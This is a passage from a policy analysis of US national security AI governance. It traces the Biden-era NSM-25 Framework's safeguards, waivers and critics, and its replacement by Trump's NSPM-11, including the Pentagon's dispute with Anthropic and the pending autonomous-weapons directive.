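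These rules gave the Chief AI Officer roles that could conflict. The officer had to promote AI within the agency, remove barriers to its use and enforce the safeguards, and could also serve as an independent reviewer. One person could therefore promote a tool, review it and waive a safeguard for it, although the reporting rule meant superiors would learn of the waiver.

Each agency also had to send the National Security Adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses, including those under waivers. Every entry had to describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing them. Agencies did not have to publish the inventory.

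### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence agency with 20,000 employees wants an AI tool that flags possible insider threats based on records of computer use, building access and travel.

The agency first checks the list of bans. The Framework would ban the tool if it flagged people solely for attending political meetings. The agency drops a proposed feature that detects anger in employees' emails, because it would violate the emotion rule unless the agency had a lawful and justified reason for it. The rest of the tool is high-impact because classifying people as insider threats is on the high-impact list. If a flag could lead to someone losing their job, the tool also counts as AI that affects federal personnel.

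For the risk assessment, the agency compares the tool with its existing method, in which security staff review alerts from simple rules. It then tests the tool on old records from a period when ten employees were real threats. The tool flags eight of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other employees, or about 200, so only about one flag in 26 is correct. The agency therefore trains its investigators to treat a flag as a reason to look further, not as proof.

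The bias check shows that the tool wrongly flags employees born abroad three times as often as others, largely because they visit relatives overseas. The agency changes how the tool weighs family travel and repeats the test.

The agency suspects that someone is leaking secrets now, but an independent evaluation would take four more months. It asks its Chief AI Officer to waive the evaluation. The officer consults the privacy officer, concludes in writing that the delay would unacceptably impede a critical operation, and grants a six-month waiver. The department head and the National Security Adviser receive the details within three days. The other safeguards still apply.

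The tool and its waiver go into the next yearly inventory. An employee who loses access to classified information partly because of a flag should be told that AI played a role, as far as law and policy allow, and can ask for a human review where feasible. The public learns only that the intelligence agencies' total number of waivers has risen by one.

### Objections and replies

Critics mainly objected that agencies would be checking their own compliance in secret. "National security agencies must not be left to police themselves," Toomey said in a statement quoted by FedScoop. *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology made the same criticism. The July letter had asked for stronger outside oversight, either by giving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent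 federal watchdog, more powers and resources or by creating an equivalent. Toomey noted that neither NSM-25 nor the Framework mentioned the board.

In *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, criticized the public reporting rules for giving few details of what the reports had to contain. Patel raised a more basic problem, that outsiders did not know which programs came under the Framework and which under M-24-10, so they could not tell which safeguards a program was supposed to have.

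The Framework required the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other departments to publish the number of waivers every year. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in their annual reports, which were to be public as far as secrecy allowed. The officials who oversaw AI reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy. Agencies also had to update their whistleblower rules so that anyone who used AI for military or intelligence purposes could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety.

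A count of waivers shows how often agencies set safeguards aside, but not which safeguards or for what purpose. It also leaves out tools that agencies decided were not high-impact, which is an easier way to avoid the rules because it requires no waiver. A low count could therefore mean that agencies complied carefully or that they were lenient in deciding which tools were high-impact.

Patel doubted that privacy officers would be strong enough. She wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights and privacy offices had failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. Reports from such offices had often contained little detail. This record is the best evidence in the dispute, because the Framework relied on the same kind of office and gave it no new power to stop a program.

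Sullivan's argument that clear rules would speed up the use of AI addresses the fear that they would slow agencies down. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among those who had this fear. Pugh warned that China would not observe American limits and wanted the government to keep checking whether the lists ruled out useful applications. Sullivan's argument does not address the ACLU's complaint, which was about who enforces the rules.

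Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, suggested in Just Security that a group of agencies led by the National Security Council should generally review high-impact operations, and that waivers of this review should be hard to get. The Framework included no such review, under which officials could have kept the details classified but still had to justify a system to people outside the agency that wanted it.

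## The memorandum under Trump, from January 2025 to its replacement

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NSM-25. He left the memorandum in place, and it stayed in force for more than 16 months.

### The review of Biden's AI policy

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. It directed his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and the National Security Adviser to review every policy, directive and other action taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that might obstruct the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant all available exemptions until they had done so. The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise M-24-10, the rules for civilian agencies.

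The review arguably covered NSM-25, since section 4.8 of the revoked order had called for the memorandum. But Executive Order 14179 did not name NSM-25, and an agency head cannot rescind a president's directive. At most, agencies could withdraw the guidance they had written under the memorandum.

Shortly before the inauguration, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, counted more than 80 required tasks in NSM-25 and predicted which would survive. Shaw expected Trump to remove the provisions on bias and discrimination first. Shaw thought model testing might last because it imposed no duty on companies, and that the measures against foreign spies and the push for more energy and computing power suited Trump's aims. Shaw was unsure whether the provisions on visas for skilled workers would survive.

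Shaw also pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum. Such an instruction could leave no public record, so NSM-25's formal status is weak evidence that agencies were following it.

The civilian rules changed first, in April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept minimum practices for high-impact AI and again exempted national security systems, which were still covered by the Framework.

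### What agencies did under the Framework

The Framework called for each department to issue its own guidance by 22 April 2025, and for yearly inventories of high-impact AI and yearly counts of waivers. No public record has surfaced that the security agencies completed any of these under Trump. This is weak evidence that the guidance and inventories weren't produced, since some of the guidance may be classified and the inventories would have gone only to the National Security Adviser. It is stronger evidence for the waiver counts, because the Framework required the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence to publish them.

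The best public evidence about the Pentagon comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. That total includes ordinary tools as well as risky ones, so it cannot substitute for the Framework's inventory.

The audit also describes how the Pentagon moved its chief digital and AI officer down one level in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. This appears to conflict with the Framework, which was still in force and required the officials overseeing AI to report directly to an agency's head or principal deputy.

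Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division supporting responsible AI within that office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a summary of the audit by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The plan dates from 2022 and is separate from NSM-25, but an office that lacked the staff for its own plan was poorly equipped to check every high-impact tool as well.

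A mistaken strike in the Iran war shows how little outsiders can tell about the safeguards in practice. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that AI systems can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like that war. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The Framework required agencies to check the data behind high-impact AI. But public information doesn't establish whether the Pentagon had classed its targeting software as high-impact, or whether AI played any part in choosing the school as a target.

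### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the department's new AI strategy, as GAO summarized it, "Responsible AI" now meant using models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

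Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits went further than the Framework, which left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 and had no general ban on mass surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the later court opinion, says the company refused to drop the limits on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

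Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes with different routes of review (Mayer Brown, 2026). A federal court in California largely sided with the company, on the ground that the government had violated its right to free speech (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

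### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending. Section 2 arranges its policy under four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to their use.
- **Adaptation:** agencies should draw on commercial and open-source AI from large and small suppliers, and may customize it or build their own where a commercial product does not suit the mission.
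- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for civil liberties.

The best-known rule, which comes under assurance, requires agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If an intelligence agency used a language model running on the vendor's servers, for example, the vendor could close the agency's account or swap in a new version that answers differently. To comply, the agency would need a contract that forbids both, or its own copy of the model on computers that the vendor cannot reach.

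It is less clear whether a vendor may still prohibit particular uses in its contract, as Anthropic did. NSPM-11 never uses the phrase "any lawful use", but if officials treat a contractual limit as a capability to "prevent use", the memorandum extends the Pentagon's policy to all the security agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, came close to this reading in its introduction to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two expert assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. The council described the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

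Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to section 2, including work they do as subcontractors. One refusal would not seem to meet that test, but the memorandum does not specify how many would. An agency head can waive the requirement for up to a year, for instance to test a product or meet an operational need, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers under NSPM-11 let an agency keep a supplier, whereas those under the Framework had set aside protections for people whom AI might harm.

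The memorandum is also meant to make any single supplier easier to replace. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the newest models from several vendors. In May, the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

NSPM-11 bars the security agencies from building or using AI for censorship, for promoting an ideology, or for surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". Like the Framework's bans on "unlawful" conduct, the surveillance ban adds nothing to existing rules. The memorandum does not define ideological bias.

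### What became of the Framework's rules

Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the Framework, but no other document fits the description better. The phrase probably also covers implementing guidance that departments wrote.

| Framework rule | Position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| No tracking people solely for exercising their rights | No specific ban; general duty to respect civil liberties |
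| No unlawful suppression of free speech or the right to a lawyer | Ban on using AI to censor free speech; right to a lawyer not mentioned |
| No unlawful discrimination | No specific ban; existing law applies |
| No detection of emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None |
| No inferring religion, race, politics and similar traits from biometrics alone | None |
| Testing and trained oversight for casualty estimates | General testing requirement for all AI |
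| No final immigration decisions by AI | None |
| Warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI | None |
| Human in the critical steps of nuclear decisions | None; a policy in statute remains |
| High-impact AI: risk assessment, independent review, bias checks, operator training | No such category; general testing requirement and a new governance policy to come |
| Written waivers of safeguards, reported within three days | None; new waivers concern contracts with vendors |
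| Yearly inventory of high-impact AI | None; the new policy must contain reporting requirements |
| Public count of waivers | None |

The loss of the nuclear rule matters less because Congress had adopted a similar principle. The defense authorization act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump cannot repeal that by memorandum. But the provision is a statement of policy, not a prohibition, and uses "should" rather than "shall not". It also focuses on carrying out the decision, while the Framework had covered the steps that inform the president as well.

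In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with a stricter rule, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang noted that the text leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and that its passage through Congress was uncertain.

### Reasons and reactions

NSPM-11 blames "previous administrations" for undue bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The White House adds in its fact sheet that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

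The charge of ideology presumably refers to the provisions on bias and discrimination, which Shaw had expected Trump to remove first. The charge of bureaucracy is hard to test without figures on how often the safeguards delayed a project or how many waivers agencies granted. Dependence on one vendor was a real concern by 2026, as the quarrel with Anthropic had shown, but NSM-25 did not require it, and Biden's procurement orders were meant to help more companies compete.

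EPIC had criticized the Framework's thin reporting rules, but it thought removing the Framework was worse. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that NSPM-11 calls for respect for civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to ensure it. EPIC also criticized the references to the privacy of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too. Although a memorandum cannot remove those rights, its wording can influence whose data officials take care to protect.

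Michael Horowitz, who led work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" in the policy. Both memorandums hold humans responsible for what AI does. He considered an update of Directive 3000.09 sensible and long expected. But he doubted that people would trust the Trump White House to carry out the language on accountability. He also asked how the country would gain from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

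Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was more favorable. He argued that the government depends on technology it neither designed nor can replicate, and that NSPM-11 lets it manage this dependence through contracts with penalties, rival suppliers and its own testing. But he thought the memorandum left open whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what a deployed system may lawfully do. He wanted Congress to write the main limits into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the memorandum in a statement by Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

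Horowitz's point about continuity holds for the general principles, but EPIC is right about the detailed rules, because NSPM-11 does not specify which uses need a bias check or an independent review. Whether this gap lasts depends on the policies the memorandum ordered agencies to write.

### The orders due in September and October 2026

Three of these documents were due within 90 days, by 3 September: an updated Directive 3000.09, a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex.

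The directive attracted the most attention. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter on 12 June that rewriting it quickly could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

A defense official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The directive's 2023 text is looser, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" can include a commander's decision to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not very worried about an update because the military wants weapons that work reliably. He thought Congress should write the human role in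 decisions about force into law.

Others wanted the update to settle what counts as a weapon. The think tank CSIS argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive's reviews would then cover some of the targeting software they now miss. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing definitions.

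The Senate committee's bill would turn the directive's review process into law and add requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. Its operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon more discretion.

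The update was still pending in late July, and no new version had become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, Hegseth has continued to pursue autonomous weapons. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

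The governance policy is more relevant to what the Framework covered. NSPM-11 assigned it to the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for national security systems. The policy should follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as is appropriate, so it could bring back a form of the high-impact safeguards. No published version is known. The annex would be secret in any case, so the lack of a public version is not evidence of delay.

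Agencies had further orders to carry out by 3 October. Besides revising procurement and forming the partnerships to protect AI laboratories, they had to start sharing data and models, train their staff and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. They also had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing systems. No public record has surfaced showing that they completed these tasks either. White House officials must review the strategy and the testing methods before publication, so finished drafts may exist.

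Until the new policies appear, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 continues to govern autonomous weapons. For other AI in national security systems, agencies have the general policy in section 2 of NSPM-11, existing law and any departmental rules that did not depend on NSM-25. M-25-21 does not apply to these systems. An intelligence agency that wanted to use AI to screen its employees for insider threats would still have to test the tool. But NSPM-11 would not stop it from scanning their emails for anger, and would not require it to compare error rates between groups or tell an employee that AI had contributed to a decision against them.
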